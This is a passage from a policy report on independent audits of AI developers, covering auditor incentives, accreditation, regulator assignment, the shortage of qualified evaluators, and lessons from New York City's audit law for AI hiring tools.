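Few inspectors catch that many. But a tester with six such clients has 54 future engagements to lose, and is better off reporting honestly whenever 54(1 − *p*) < 50, or *p* is above about 7%. Accreditation should therefore work best on firms with many clients and worst on a small specialist that depends on one lab. If nobody repeats the tests, *p* is close to zero and accreditation has almost no effect. Many of Gujarat's auditors reported false readings even though they could lose their certificates.

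**Assignment by a regulator** takes the choice of auditor away from the company. If Larkfield can't influence who audits it next year, this year's auditor gains nothing by pleasing it. The Gujarat trial tested random assignment only as part of a package, so nobody knows what it would achieve alone. An AI regulator would also find it harder than a pollution board to pick at random, since a firm that is good at cybersecurity may know nothing about viruses. Assignment also depends on trust in the regulator, and the worries about political control of the American testing centre would apply with more force to an office that assigned auditors to companies.

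**Pooled funding** is probably the easiest remedy for companies to accept, but it changes little if they still choose their testers.

These remedies work better together, but combining them costs more. Desai warns that an elaborate assurance process could be too expensive for smaller developers. This matters less for the Illinois audit, which applies only to large frontier developers, than for rules that would cover every firm selling an AI product.

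### Too few auditors

All of these schemes need auditors, and there may be too few. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objected that the Illinois law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. The accord's six signatories have an earlier deadline, with less than four weeks to hire an auditor after the schedule was announced.

Desai divides the necessary skills between two groups. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and weigh its evidence. Neither group can automatically do the other's job. The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a company could hire from only one group and leave half of the work to someone less qualified.

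Accountants have begun to combine standard examinations of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents. Desai points to a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which certifies AI agents, in which testers repeat the technical tests every quarter. This combination may suit a bank buying a customer-service agent, but it is less clear that it would reveal whether a new model could help someone make nerve gas.

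The shortage of evaluators makes them less dependent on any one developer, but it also makes strict independence rules harder to apply. A good evaluator with more offers than it can accept loses little by annoying one developer, because it can replace the lost work. But strict rules on past jobs and financial ties would shrink an already small pool, since many of the people who understand frontier models have worked at the companies that build them. A regulator that insisted on complete separation in 2028 might get auditors who had no conflicts of interest but missed most of the problems. It looks better to start with a ban on current ties and a waiting period for former employees, then tighten the rules as more people train.

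### When an audit protects the company

The Center for Democracy and Technology, which does not sell audits, warns that badly designed assessment may protect companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

The city's rules disqualify an auditor who helped to develop or use the tool, works for the employer or the vendor, or has a financial interest in either. This makes the law stricter on independence than the White House pledges. But it covers only tools that largely replace human judgement in a hiring decision, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in the city and found audit reports from 18. They could not tell how many of the others had broken the law and how many had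 concluded that it didn't apply to them.
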